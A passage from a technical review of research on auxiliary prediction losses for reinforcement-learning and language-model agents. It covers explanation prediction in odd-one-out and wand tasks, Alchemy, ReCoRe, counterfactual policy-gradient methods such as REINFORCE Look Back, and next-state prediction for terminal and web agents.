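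P(y | h, do(x)) ≠ P(y | h, x) for at least one relevant pair of h and x.

If the two sides are equal everywhere, both targets have the same best predictor, so the network should learn the same thing whether or not the target is called causal. The two sides are equal when an agent that observes the full state predicts the results of its own well-explored actions.

The patients whose doctors treated mainly severe cases provide a target that passes this test, because treated patients recover less often in the records, but treatment would raise the recovery rate in a randomized trial. The variable x doesn't have to be one of the agent's actions. In the game with red and blue doors, x could be a door's color, since painting a locked door blue doesn't unlock it.

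Self-prediction may not distinguish between actions. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practical systems usually give the predictor the action as input, whereas the theory by Tang and colleagues averages over the policy's actions. If the policy turns left at a junction nine times out of ten, the averaged target mostly reflects the left corridor. Training then does little to make the features encode what a right turn would lead to.

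VIGOR is closer to causal training, because altering an image is an intervention on its appearance. But the researchers assumed that the background has no effect on what happens next, so the model did not have to discover this.

The same test applies to agents trained to predict explanations and to language-model agents trained to predict the results of their actions. Passing the test doesn't guarantee better features. If the correct answer to "does the door's color affect whether it opens?" is "no" in every training example, the network can learn to output "no" without using its observation of the door, and the loss won't train the encoder to represent anything about locks.

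## Experiments in which agents are trained to predict causal facts

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether predicting causal facts improves policies. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents to predict short written explanations of why a choice was right or wrong, and compared them with agents that learned the same tasks without explanations. The agents that predicted explanations succeeded much more often. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the causal content, because a programmer who knew the answers wrote the explanations.

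### The odd-one-out tasks

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to choose the odd one out. The objects differ in color, texture, position and either shape (in a 2D version) or size (in a 3D version). One object is unique in one of these properties, such as the only green one. The values of the other properties come in pairs, such as two triangles and two squares, so the agent has to compare all four objects. A correct choice earns a reward of 1. In 2D the agent sees the whole room, but in 3D it sees only what is in front of it and has to remember the rest.

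An image encoder feeds a transformer that serves as the agent's memory, and several heads receive the transformer's output. Two heads produce the policy and the value estimate. The explanation head, a small recurrent network, generates a sentence word by word, and its error is the auxiliary loss.

The environment's program generates the target sentences. When the agent is next to an object, the target is a property explanation, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses an object, the target is a reward explanation, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent never receives these sentences as input, so it doesn't need them after training.

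In the 3D tasks, agents trained to predict explanations chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.5% for agents that weren't and 25% for random guessing. In the 2D tasks, the figures were 91.3% with explanation prediction and 61.9% without. Each condition had only three training runs in 3D and five in 2D, but results varied by about two percentage points or less between runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

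Without explanations, the 2D agents solved the task when position was the relevant property and partly solved it when color was, but they barely learned the harder properties, shape and texture. Explanations brought no benefit in a simpler version where only position and color ever mattered.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on causal facts. In 3D, agents that predicted only property explanations learned about as well as agents that predicted both types, while agents that predicted only reward explanations benefited less. A property explanation, such as a sentence calling an object red and triangular, doesn't state what causes the reward. Even the reward explanations fail the earlier test for a causal target, because they follow entirely from what the agent has seen and which object it chose.

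### When several features predict the reward equally well

In the second experiment, the correct object in training was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by following any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique property. This is a state shift, since the properties occur in new combinations.

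Agents trained without explanations chose the unique color 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents trained with color-only explanations chose the unique color 95.5% of the time, those with shape-only explanations chose the unique shape 87.5% of the time, and those with texture-only explanations chose the unique texture 86.2% of the time. Each condition had three runs.

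Here the explanations do supply information that the rewards can't, because the training data fit three different causes of reward equally well, just as the doctors' records fit treatments with opposite effects. The experiment measures which property the policy follows, and the agents would presumably follow a false explanation just as closely. The auxiliary loss can steer a policy towards a feature, but someone has to know which feature is right. If shape actually earned the reward, an agent trained with color explanations would be right at most 4.5% of the time, far less often than an agent trained without explanations.

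### Learning to experiment

The third task comes closest to learning about interventions. In each episode, only one of color, shape and texture determines the reward, and the agent can't observe which. It has three trials to find out, and in each it can use a magic wand once to change one property of an object. A correct choice in these trials earns 1 point. In the fourth and final trial, a correct choice earns 10 points, the wand no longer works, and one object is unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture.

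On easy levels, all the objects start identical in these properties, so the agent changes one object and picks it to see whether it earns a reward. On hard levels, each property value is shared by two objects at the start. If there are two red objects and two blue ones, turning a red object blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent has to change one object and then pick another.

An agent that tries one property at a time and sticks with the right one once it finds it would average 12 points per episode. An agent that picks properties at random and then guesses among the three unique objects would average about 4.3.

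Agents with explanations were right 96.9% of the time on easy levels and 90.5% on hard ones, compared with 24.0% and 24.6% for agents without them. Each condition had four runs. The reward explanations in this task also named the relevant property, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares".

The agent had to predict such a sentence and did not receive it as input, so it could not read the answer from it. To predict the sentence, the agent had to remember which changes it had made and which had earned a reward, and the policy needed the same information in the last trial. The explanation loss did not reward the agent for choosing informative experiments, so the agent had to learn to do that from the points.

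The rule changes between episodes, which makes this a mechanism shift, but the agents encountered all three possible rules in training. The experiment therefore shows that they learned to identify a familiar rule, but it does not show whether they could cope with a new one.

### Privileged labels and what the controls rule out

The main objection is that the labels come from a program with access to the hidden rule and indicate what matters. The agents may have benefited from the programmer's knowledge rather than from learning the effects of interventions.

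Lampinen and colleagues note that reward alone is enough, in principle, to learn most of their tasks. In the basic task and the wand task, the explanations therefore make the solution easier to find but don't change what it is, and the controls narrow down the possible sources of the gain. In the second experiment, reward alone is not enough, because only the explanations distinguish between the three properties.

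The results suggest that explanations did more than provide an additional training signal. All the agents in the main 2D experiment also learned to reconstruct the image, which provides far more information at every step than a sentence does, yet those without explanations reached only 61.9%. Removing the reconstruction loss from agents with explanations did little harm, in two runs per condition.

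Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether predicting any structured text might help by reducing overfitting. They trained agents to predict explanations drawn at random from those possible in any room, and this had no benefit.

In a subtler control, the explanations were true of the current room but had nothing to do with what the agent had just done. In the basic 2D task, agents given these explanations learned much more slowly than agents given the normal ones, but eventually did about as well. In the wand task, they learned nothing. The same well-informed program produced both kinds of explanation, so privileged information is not sufficient by itself. But randomly chosen explanations are also harder to predict, which may account for some of the difference. Both tests with altered explanations had three runs per condition.

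Giving agents the explanations as input did not help either. Using them as both input and target was worse than using them only as a target, probably because the agent could copy the sentence without learning anything about the task. This supports the view that the benefit comes from the features the agent learns by predicting explanations. In another control, the agent had to find an object with a named property, such as a red object, in half of the episodes. This taught the agent the properties through reward, but it did not learn the odd-one-out task any faster.

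The best evidence that the causal content of explanations helps comes from testing the two types of explanation separately in the wand task. On hard levels, agents learned nothing with property explanations alone and learned somewhat with reward explanations alone. They needed both to master the task in the time available. Each type was tested alone in only two runs.

None of these controls keeps the programmer's knowledge constant while changing only whether the label is causal. That would require a non-causal label that is equally informative about the solution, arrives at the same moment and is equally easy to predict. Another useful test would replace the program's explanations with conclusions the agent draws from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not be available automatically outside such environments. They suggest that pretrained models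 could describe objects, but expect that people may have to supply the causal explanations.

### Alchemy: predicting the hidden rules helped less

An earlier experiment compared a causal target with a simpler one. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does to each kind of stone. The chemistry is one of 167,424 possibilities, and it stays the same for the ten trials of an episode and then changes. Some regularities always hold, such as the red potion having the opposite effect to the green one.

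A strong agent without a world model scored 155.4 in a symbolic version of the game, which lists the features of the stones and potions instead of showing images. A simple rule that uses potions at random scored 145.7, and a near-optimal player that kept track of every possible chemistry scored 284.4. When the agent received the true chemistry as an extra input, it scored almost as high as that player, so it could use the causal facts but had not learned to infer them.

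The researchers then added auxiliary losses, one that trained the agent to predict the chemistry and others that trained it to count the stones with each feature and the potions of each color. Counting raised the agent's score in the symbolic game close to the near-optimal player's, with no extra input at test time. Predicting the chemistry helped much less, and training was slower and varied more between runs.

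This result weakens both the causal claim and the privileged-label objection. The counts were the better target even though they are not causal facts. In the symbolic game, they also contain no privileged information, because the agent can work them out from its current observation. Wang, King and colleagues suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as hard as playing well, whereas counting is easy to learn and useful. The odd-one-out results fit this account because those agents learned to predict explanations well before they mastered the tasks.

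The symbolic agents trained for a billion episodes, or about 6,000 for each possible chemistry. The game therefore tests whether an agent can identify which of many familiar sets of rules applies, as the wand task does on a smaller scale. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on symbolic Alchemy from planning with a learned model, so auxiliary losses are not the only way to improve at the game.

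### ReCoRe: predicting what an intervention leaves unchanged

A prediction target can also be useful because it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. In *ReCoRe*, Poudel, Pandya and colleagues trained a simulated robot to navigate to a given point in a house. They altered the colors and other details of its camera images, and trained its world model to predict the distance to every visible surface. Changing a wall's color doesn't change its distance, so the correct prediction is the same for the original and altered images. They also used a contrastive loss to train the encoder to give two altered versions of the same image similar features.

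The agent was based on DreamerV2. It trained in five scenes and then had to navigate in three new scenes with new textures. The table shows average success over three training runs of 500,000 steps.

| Agent | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.5% |
| DreamerV2 with altered images | 13.0% |
| ReCoRe | 59.7% |
| ReCoRe without distance prediction | 0.8% |
| ReCoRe predicting the image instead of distance | 19.2% |
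| ReCoRe with altered images but no contrastive loss | 22.1% |

The fall to 0.8% exaggerates the value of predicting distance. In DreamerV2, the policy's own loss doesn't train the encoder, so removing the distance loss left the encoder with too little to learn from, and its features collapsed. The comparison with image prediction is fairer, and predicting distance instead of images still tripled the success rate. DreamerV2 with features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained vision model, reached 50.0%. After only 100,000 steps, its success rate was 37.1%, close to ReCoRe's 36.0%.

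The distance labels came from the simulator, but a real robot could get them from a depth camera, so they are less privileged than explanations of a hidden rule. The causal knowledge lies mainly in the choice of prediction target. In an earlier version of the work, *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features*, Poudel, Pandya and Cipolla (2022) describe altering an image as an intervention on its style. They assume that style does not matter for the task, and acknowledge that their method ignores hidden confounders.

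### Learning from an expert's experiments

An agent may also learn to use causal facts without predicting them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert in a system of five variables, with a new causal graph in each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agents learned only to predict the expert's actions from recordings.

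In the training recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the main influence on E or lay on the causal path to E from the best variable to change. The agents ran their own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's much more often than they matched those of simpler rules based on correlations. This test is harder than the wand task because the mechanism shift involves a causal link that was absent from training.

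The expert here starts each episode without knowing the graph and responds only to results that the imitator can also see, so the earlier problem of models mistaking their own actions for an expert's does not arise.

Agents trained on 1,277 graph structures performed well, but those trained on 428 did less well, and those trained on 195 overfit substantially. Agents that could only observe the variables, in both training and testing, did much worse than agents that could set them.

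Lampinen, Chan and colleagues also repeated the wand task and the experiment with three matching features, using imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Predicting explanations again helped agents learn to experiment, and again determined which feature they followed. This extends the 2022 results beyond reinforcement learning, but the two studies shared environments and several researchers. The later study also tested Chinchilla, a language model, by giving it four worked examples of the wand task. When the correct property had never been correct in those examples, the model succeeded only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations worked as input here, perhaps because the model already understood the language.

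### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The odd-one-out experiments appear not to have been independently replicated, and they have few direct successors. The closest is *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026). Its agents had to discover hidden rules in a grid world, such as which objects to bring together to make a new one, and received a single reward at the end. An auxiliary head predicted a short text giving the agent's position, goal, next subgoal, last action, progress and inventory.

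Over ten runs per task, the agent with the text did better than the same agent without it on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and about 40% of the 15 hard ones. Both agents solved the easy tasks, and neither could solve the hardest. The researchers compared learning on each task and did not test the agents under changed conditions.

The subgoal is the most causal part of the text, because the program computes it from the hidden rules. But in one medium task, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal had an average return of about 0.1, while agents that predicted only the position, last action and progress did well. As in Alchemy, simpler facts about the current situation were better prediction targets. Nasir and colleagues ran these comparisons on only a few tasks.

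In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025), agents learned a summary of the past by predicting their own next observations and rewards, without privileged labels. In one task, one of ten slot machines pays 5 and the others pay 1, so a random choice earns 1.4 on average. An eleventh machine pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which machine is best. The researchers report that in tasks like this, where getting information means giving up reward, only agents with the prediction loss learned the best policy. The tasks are small and the agents were trained on ordinary prediction rather than on causal facts specifically, but the results suggest that an agent can learn to experiment without a programmer's explanations.

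Related papers address different questions. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) examines whether robots benefit from learning to predict reasoning steps even if they skip the reasoning when they act. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs to explain trained agents to people, but does not use the explanations to train the agents.

| Experiment | Target predicted | Source of the labels | Kind of shift | Effect on return |
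|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out, 3D | Object properties and reasons for reward | Environment's program | None beyond new arrangements of objects | Success rose from 29.5% to 92.7% |
| Three matching features | One property of the object and its link to reward | Environment's program | State shift | Not measured; policy followed the explained property at least 86% of the time |
| Wand task, hard levels | Properties, reasons for reward and the hidden rule | Environment's program | Mechanism shift among familiar rules | Success rose from 24.6% to 90.5% |
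| Symbolic Alchemy | Counts of stones and potions | Simulator, though the agent can see the answer | Mechanism shift among familiar rules | Rose from near the random rule to near the best player |
| Symbolic Alchemy | Hidden chemistry | Simulator | Mechanism shift among familiar rules | Much smaller benefit than from counts |
| ReCoRe | Distance to surfaces | Simulator | State shift: new scenes and textures | Success of 59.7%, against 19.2% when predicting images |
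| Five-variable graphs | Expert's next action | Recordings of the expert | Mechanism shift with new causal links | Close to the best possible; no causal auxiliary loss |
| Grid world with hidden rules | Description of the agent's situation | Simulator and the agent's own value estimates | None tested | Higher on all medium tasks; goal and subgoal alone did not help |
| Slot machines with a clue | Next observation and reward | Agent's own experience | Mechanism shift among familiar rules | Only agents with the prediction loss learned the best policy |

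## Predicting what would have happened under another action

An agent can create causal targets without a programmer by looking back at an episode and predicting how it would have gone under a different action, with the same chance events. These counterfactual predictions can speed up learning by separating the effect of an action from luck. But they require more knowledge than interventional predictions, and even unlimited experiments may not provide that knowledge.

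### Infer, change, predict again

The severely ill patients in the earlier example recover 60% of the time with treatment and 30% without it. The doctor treated one of these patients, and the patient recovered. Would the patient have recovered without treatment?

A structural causal model answers in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. The first is to infer from the episode e which background values u could have produced it. The second is to replace the action with the alternative a′. The third is to run the mechanisms again with the inferred background values:

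P(yₐ′ | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · P(y | a′, u).

The last factor is 1 if u leads to outcome y under a′ and 0 otherwise. An interventional prediction uses P(u) instead of P(u | e) because it doesn't concern a particular episode.

Here u is the way a patient responds to treatment. The table shows two models of how common each response is among severe cases.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30% | 0% |
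| Recovers only with treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 40% | 10% |

Both models predict that 60% of patients recover if everyone gets the treatment and 30% if no one does. They make the same predictions for every intervention, and no patient is ever both treated and untreated, so even an unlimited randomized trial can't distinguish them. But in model A, half of the treated patients who recover would have recovered without the treatment, while in model B none would have.

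Both models recommend treatment, so the disagreement doesn't matter for choosing a policy. It would matter in a malpractice case, where a court needs to know whether a different decision would have saved a particular patient. More generally, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that a model can represent chance in different ways without changing its answers to observational or interventional questions, but the choice can change its answers to counterfactual ones.

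If we assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the third row must be zero, which leaves only model A. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe this kind of assumption as plausible but untestable, and show that the problem also arises with more than two outcomes. In their example, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first action led to outcome 2, the second would have led to outcome 3 or outcome 4, depending on how the model turns a random number into an outcome.

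Outcome 3 is a strange answer because switching actions makes it less likely but doesn't change the probability of outcome 2. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers by adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, then choosing the outcome with the highest total. This determines a single counterfactual distribution, but no data can confirm that it is correct.

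Someone who knows the result of setting any combination of variables may still need substantial extra information to answer counterfactual questions. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) constructs systems of n binary variables in which the number of extra bits needed is, in the worst case, proportional to n².

### Cancelling luck

Counterfactuals can still help an agent learn which action is better. Suppose the return is the sum of luck, which is +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the action's effect, which is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The agent takes the good action, has bad luck and gets −9. If the agent chooses at random, its average return is 0.5. An ordinary learning algorithm that compares −9 with this average would make the good action less likely.

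A counterfactual model infers from the return of −9 that the luck was −10, and predicts that the bad action would have returned −10. The difference is −9 − (−10) = 1, which is exactly the effect of the action. With good luck, the difference would be 11 − 10 = 1.

If the agent instead tries each action in a separate episode, the difference between the returns is 21, 1, 1 or −19, depending on luck in each episode. The average is still 1, but the variance is 200, so the agent needs about 800 pairs of episodes to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.5.

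### REINFORCE Look Back

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, build this comparison into a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise expected return. Their algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back, estimates that direction from groups of m trajectories:

gradient ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ⁽ʲ⁾ − bₜ⁽ʲ⁾) · ∇ log π(aₜ⁽ʲ⁾ | sₜ⁽ʲ⁾).

Here j numbers the trajectories in a group, Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and the baseline bₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the average return of the other m − 1 trajectories. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. One trajectory in each group is real. The others are imagined. They start from the same real state and have their own actions, but reuse the real trajectory's chance events. An older algorithm, RLOO, uses the same formula with separate chance events for each trajectory.

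In the example with luck of +10 or −10, if the policy chooses each action half the time and its only parameter is the log-odds of the good action, the true gradient is 0.25. With groups of two, both algorithms give 0.25 on average, but the variance is about 25.06 for RLOO and 0.06 for REINFORCE Look Back.

Kim and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under three main conditions. The counterfactuals must be exact. The chance events must be independent of one another and of the randomness in the agent's choices. The probabilities of these events must not depend on the policy. The proof doesn't cover cases where a hidden factor persists from step to step, because such a factor breaks the independence condition and may confound actions and outcomes.

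The counterfactuals don't have to come from the true causal model, because any model with the right transition probabilities gives the correct average. In the patient example, model A predicts a 50% chance of recovery without treatment for treated patients who recovered and zero for those who didn't, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Model B predicts zero and 75% for the same two groups, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Both averages match the interventional prediction because the errors about individuals cancel out.

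The choice of model does affect the variance. Let σ_luck be the standard deviation of the part of the return that depends on chance but not on the actions, and let σ_inter measure how much the effects of the actions vary with chance. REINFORCE Look Back is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter.

For groups of four, luck must be at least about 3.8 times as large as the interaction, σ_inter. In the example, the good action always adds 1, so σ_inter is zero and the condition holds.

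Sharing chance events can increase variance and slow learning if those events determine which action is better. Kim and colleagues tested a one-step problem of this kind with groups of four. Without shared luck, their method had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO and learned slightly more slowly. The variances were equal when σ_luck was 1.58 times σ_inter, so the general condition is conservative. When σ_luck was three times σ_inter, their method had 35% of RLOO's variance.

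### Why a counterfactual model can be easier to learn

In the browser game Chrome Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random. An ordinary world model has to generate the next obstacle. A counterfactual model is given the obstacle that actually appeared and only has to predict where the dinosaur would have been under another action.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true counterfactual model is among M candidates, fitting a model to N pairs of transitions, each pair sharing the same chance events, gives an expected error of at most (1 + ln M)/N. This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the chance events are. An ordinary model also has to learn the distribution of those events. In the worst case, it is therefore less accurate even with 2N separate transitions, if the chance events take enough different values or move the next state much further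 than the action does.

They tested this on a task where the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and has to choose the same number, but noise added to its choice affects the reward. When the noise had a standard deviation of 60, the gradient estimated with an ordinary learned model had a bias 1.79 times as large as the gradient itself. With a counterfactual model, that ratio was 0.003, and the variance of the estimate was about 44 times lower. With almost no noise, the two estimates had the same variance.

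Producing pairs of outcomes that have different actions but identical chance events usually requires a simulator. For Chrome Dino, the researchers instead used 150,000 recorded decisions to train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next image. They ran the model backwards to find the noise that would produce the real next image, then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action.

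Policies trained with these counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for RLOO with the same diffusion model, averaged over 15 runs. RLOO's results varied so much between runs that a few failures may explain much of the gap. PPO, a standard algorithm that uses no world model, hit 3.3%. Training with the counterfactual model took about ten times as long as training in the game itself. In a task where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, the counterfactual method succeeded 98.2% of the time and PPO 98.1%. The method improves on similar algorithms, but these two tasks don't show an advantage over PPO.

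Lower variance doesn't always raise return. In RiverSwim, a small task where the agent swims against a current, sharing chance events roughly halved the variance near the best policy, but final returns were almost identical.

### Earlier uses of counterfactual experience

The earlier paper *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used counterfactuals to make imagined experience more realistic. It introduced counterfactually guided policy search, which infers the hidden circumstances of a recorded episode, replays them with different actions and trains the policy on the results.

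One experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Each square had a 90% chance of appearing empty at each step, so the agent could see little of the puzzle at once. A model that generated puzzles from scratch often produced unsolvable ones. Inferring the puzzle from a complete 50-step episode was reliable and gave much more accurate estimates of how well a policy would do. Policies trained on the inferred puzzles also received more reward than those trained on the generated ones.

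The test conditions favored the method. The researchers gave it the true rules of the game, trained the inference network with access to the hidden puzzles, and used an expert policy to help generate the imagined trajectories. The experiment shows that realistic starting points help when the rules are known, but not that an agent can learn the whole causal model from its own observations.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a different method to remove the effect of luck. According to Kim and colleagues, it learns a baseline from information available after the action and adds a loss to keep that information independent of the action. It doesn't generate alternative trajectories.

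*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduces a method that creates new transitions by recombining parts of real ones. If a robot's two arms are too far apart to touch, the method can pair the left arm's movement from one recording with the right arm's movement from another. With 1,000 recordings of two independent arms, this gives up to a million combinations. The method doesn't have to infer any chance events, because each arm's recorded movement already includes their effects. The parts do have to be independent, so the method checks both original transitions and the new one with a learned local causal graph.

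In a version of Pong with 25,000 recorded transitions, adding an equal number of recombined ones raised the success rate from 13.2% to 43.8%. Adding transitions generated by a learned dynamics model instead raised it only to 18.5%. With 250,000 real transitions, the best mix of real and recombined data raised the success rate from 78.2% to 87.8%. *MoCoDA* (2022) later added a learned dynamics model to relax some of the method's assumptions.

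### Wrong inferences and changed environments

The comparison between actions depends on inferring the right circumstances. In the example with luck of +10 or −10, suppose the agent takes the good action and gets −9, but the model attributes the whole −9 to luck. It then predicts −9 for the bad action too, and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. If the model instead attributes the low reward to the action and infers good luck, it predicts +10 for the bad action, and the agent learns to avoid the good one. Buesing and colleagues warn of this second mistake, which makes the alternatives look too attractive. If the inferred luck is random, the comparison is still right on average, but its variance is as high as when comparing separate episodes.

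Kim and colleagues prove that the bias in their gradient is at most proportional to the average error in the model's predicted returns. They also tested the model for errors in Chrome Dino. A classifier could identify the real action from the inferred noise 98% of the time, although the noise should contain no information about it. But the classifier could not identify the real action from the generated images, and the measured bias in the gradient was small. The model's errors mainly increased the gradient's variance, to between 1.4 and 2.3 times its value with exact counterfactuals.

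Recombining data can produce invalid transitions if the causal graph is wrong. For example, if two balls are about to collide but the graph shows them as independent, the method can create a transition where one passes through the other. Pitis and colleagues warn that such data can make the agent worse.

None of these three studies changed the environment's rules between training and testing, so their results, like the CausalVAE plug-in's retrieval scores, provide little evidence about mechanism shifts. Unlike those scores, the results do measure return. The Sokoban puzzles were new but came from the same generator. Pitis and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar combinations of parts could make agents more robust, which would help with state shifts, but they tested only learning and performance under the original conditions.

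Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, infer lasting hidden properties, such as mass and friction, and use them to predict how a scene would have unfolded if it had started differently. A robot on the polished table would need to re-estimate friction, but for reinforcement learning they report a different benefit, that agents need less experience. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) addresses transfer directly and warns that it is hard to do reliably when the data can't determine the counterfactuals.

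## Language-model agents and robots trained to predict the results of their actions

Language-model agents act by writing text, such as terminal commands, and reading the output. Many robots run on large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers of both use next-state prediction in four ways: as training before the agent learns to act, as an extra loss while it learns, as a simulator for practice, and as a check on proposed actions. Only results from the first two can show that learning to predict gives the policy better features, because simulators and checks can raise return by other means.

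### Two meanings of "causal"

In work on large neural networks, "causal" often refers to order in time. Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in a sequence, and engineers call it causal if each position can use only earlier ones. For example, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes a robot model that generates video frames and actions in sequence.

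Hiding future inputs from a model doesn't prevent confounding. A network with causal attention would make the same mistake about hugging as the partial model in FuzzyBear if it had the same inputs and data.

*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action Conditioned World Models* (Wei, 2026) uses "causal" in a sense closer to the effects of actions. Wei reports gains in how well the predicted video follows the robot's actions, which measures prediction, not return.

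By the earlier criterion, most of the prediction targets below aren't causal. A language-model agent chooses its commands from a transcript that the predictor also receives, so observational and interventional predictions agree for commands it has tried often enough. These experiments can show that ordinary prediction helps, but not that causal prediction helps more.

### Prediction before learning to act

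Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from an expert's recorded demonstrations. At each recorded state, the agent proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and record what happens. On a flight-booking page, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The network first learns to predict the next state s′ from the state s and the action a, by minimizing

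L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a).

The same network then learns to imitate the expert. Neither stage needs rewards. The added records show the results of alternative actions, which the demonstrations lack because they include only one action in each state.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. With the same number of training steps, models that first learned to predict the results of their actions did better than models trained only to imitate in all 24 comparisons. Most gains were between 2 and 6 percentage points. The largest was in a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%.

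The benefit also held under changed conditions in the three environments where the researchers tested this, but its size varied a lot. The largest model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. On a tool-use benchmark where functions or arguments were missing, it rose only from 6.7% to 7.6%. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning in three environments, the models that had learned to predict also ended with better performance.

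One control trained the model to prefer the expert's action to the same alternative actions, without using their results. In the online shop, the largest model succeeded 47.3% of the time after imitation alone, 53.1% with preference training and 58.6% with next-state prediction. This suggests that the results themselves were useful. But preference training was unstable, and 53.1% was its best score before it collapsed, so a better version might close the gap.

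In a second method, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the action. This raised the largest model's success at travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%, compared with 25.0% for next-state prediction. When the model wrote its reasons without seeing the results of the alternatives, training on those reasons lowered its success in the online shop from 47.3% to 25.0%. Unlike in the odd-one-out experiments, where a programmer's code supplied the explanations, the model here derives them from actual outcomes. The demonstrations still determine which action it justifies.

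*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, applies prediction training to a larger, 35-billion-parameter model. The team used reinforcement learning to train the model to predict how a computer system would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print. The model reasoned in writing before each prediction but used no tools. The team then compared the model's performance as an agent before and after this training.

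| Benchmark | Main task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal tasks | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing software | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital work | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday digital work | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

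The gains extended to the last three benchmarks, even though the prediction training included no data from their domains. The team describes this training as a warm-up for agent training, but the scores come from the model without any further training.

Examples of the model's reasoning suggest how prediction could help. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before prediction training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying different routes. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the route, so it added the list to the table of recipients. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the accuracy of the model's explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

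Other skills may have improved along with prediction, so this is weaker evidence that better prediction caused the gains than the Qwen team suggests. The team treats the evidence as direct, though it notes that accurate prediction also requires reasoning, following instructions and handling long inputs. The comparison doesn't show whether the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task would have worked as well.

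### Prediction beside reinforcement learning

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of prediction better. Its terminal agents get a reward only if they complete the whole task. With the smallest model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, so most attempts provided little to learn from. ECHO adds an auxiliary loss, with weight λ, for predicting what the terminal prints.

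The researchers compared runs with and without this loss, using the same training tasks and number of steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each agent made five attempts per task. An agent with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts (5.17%) with the prediction loss and 12 (2.70%) without it. An agent with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 10.79% of attempts with the loss and 5.17% without it. But for an agent that had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, the loss raised the success rate only from 7.64% to 7.87%. On held-out tasks more like the training tasks, the loss raised all three agents' success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points.

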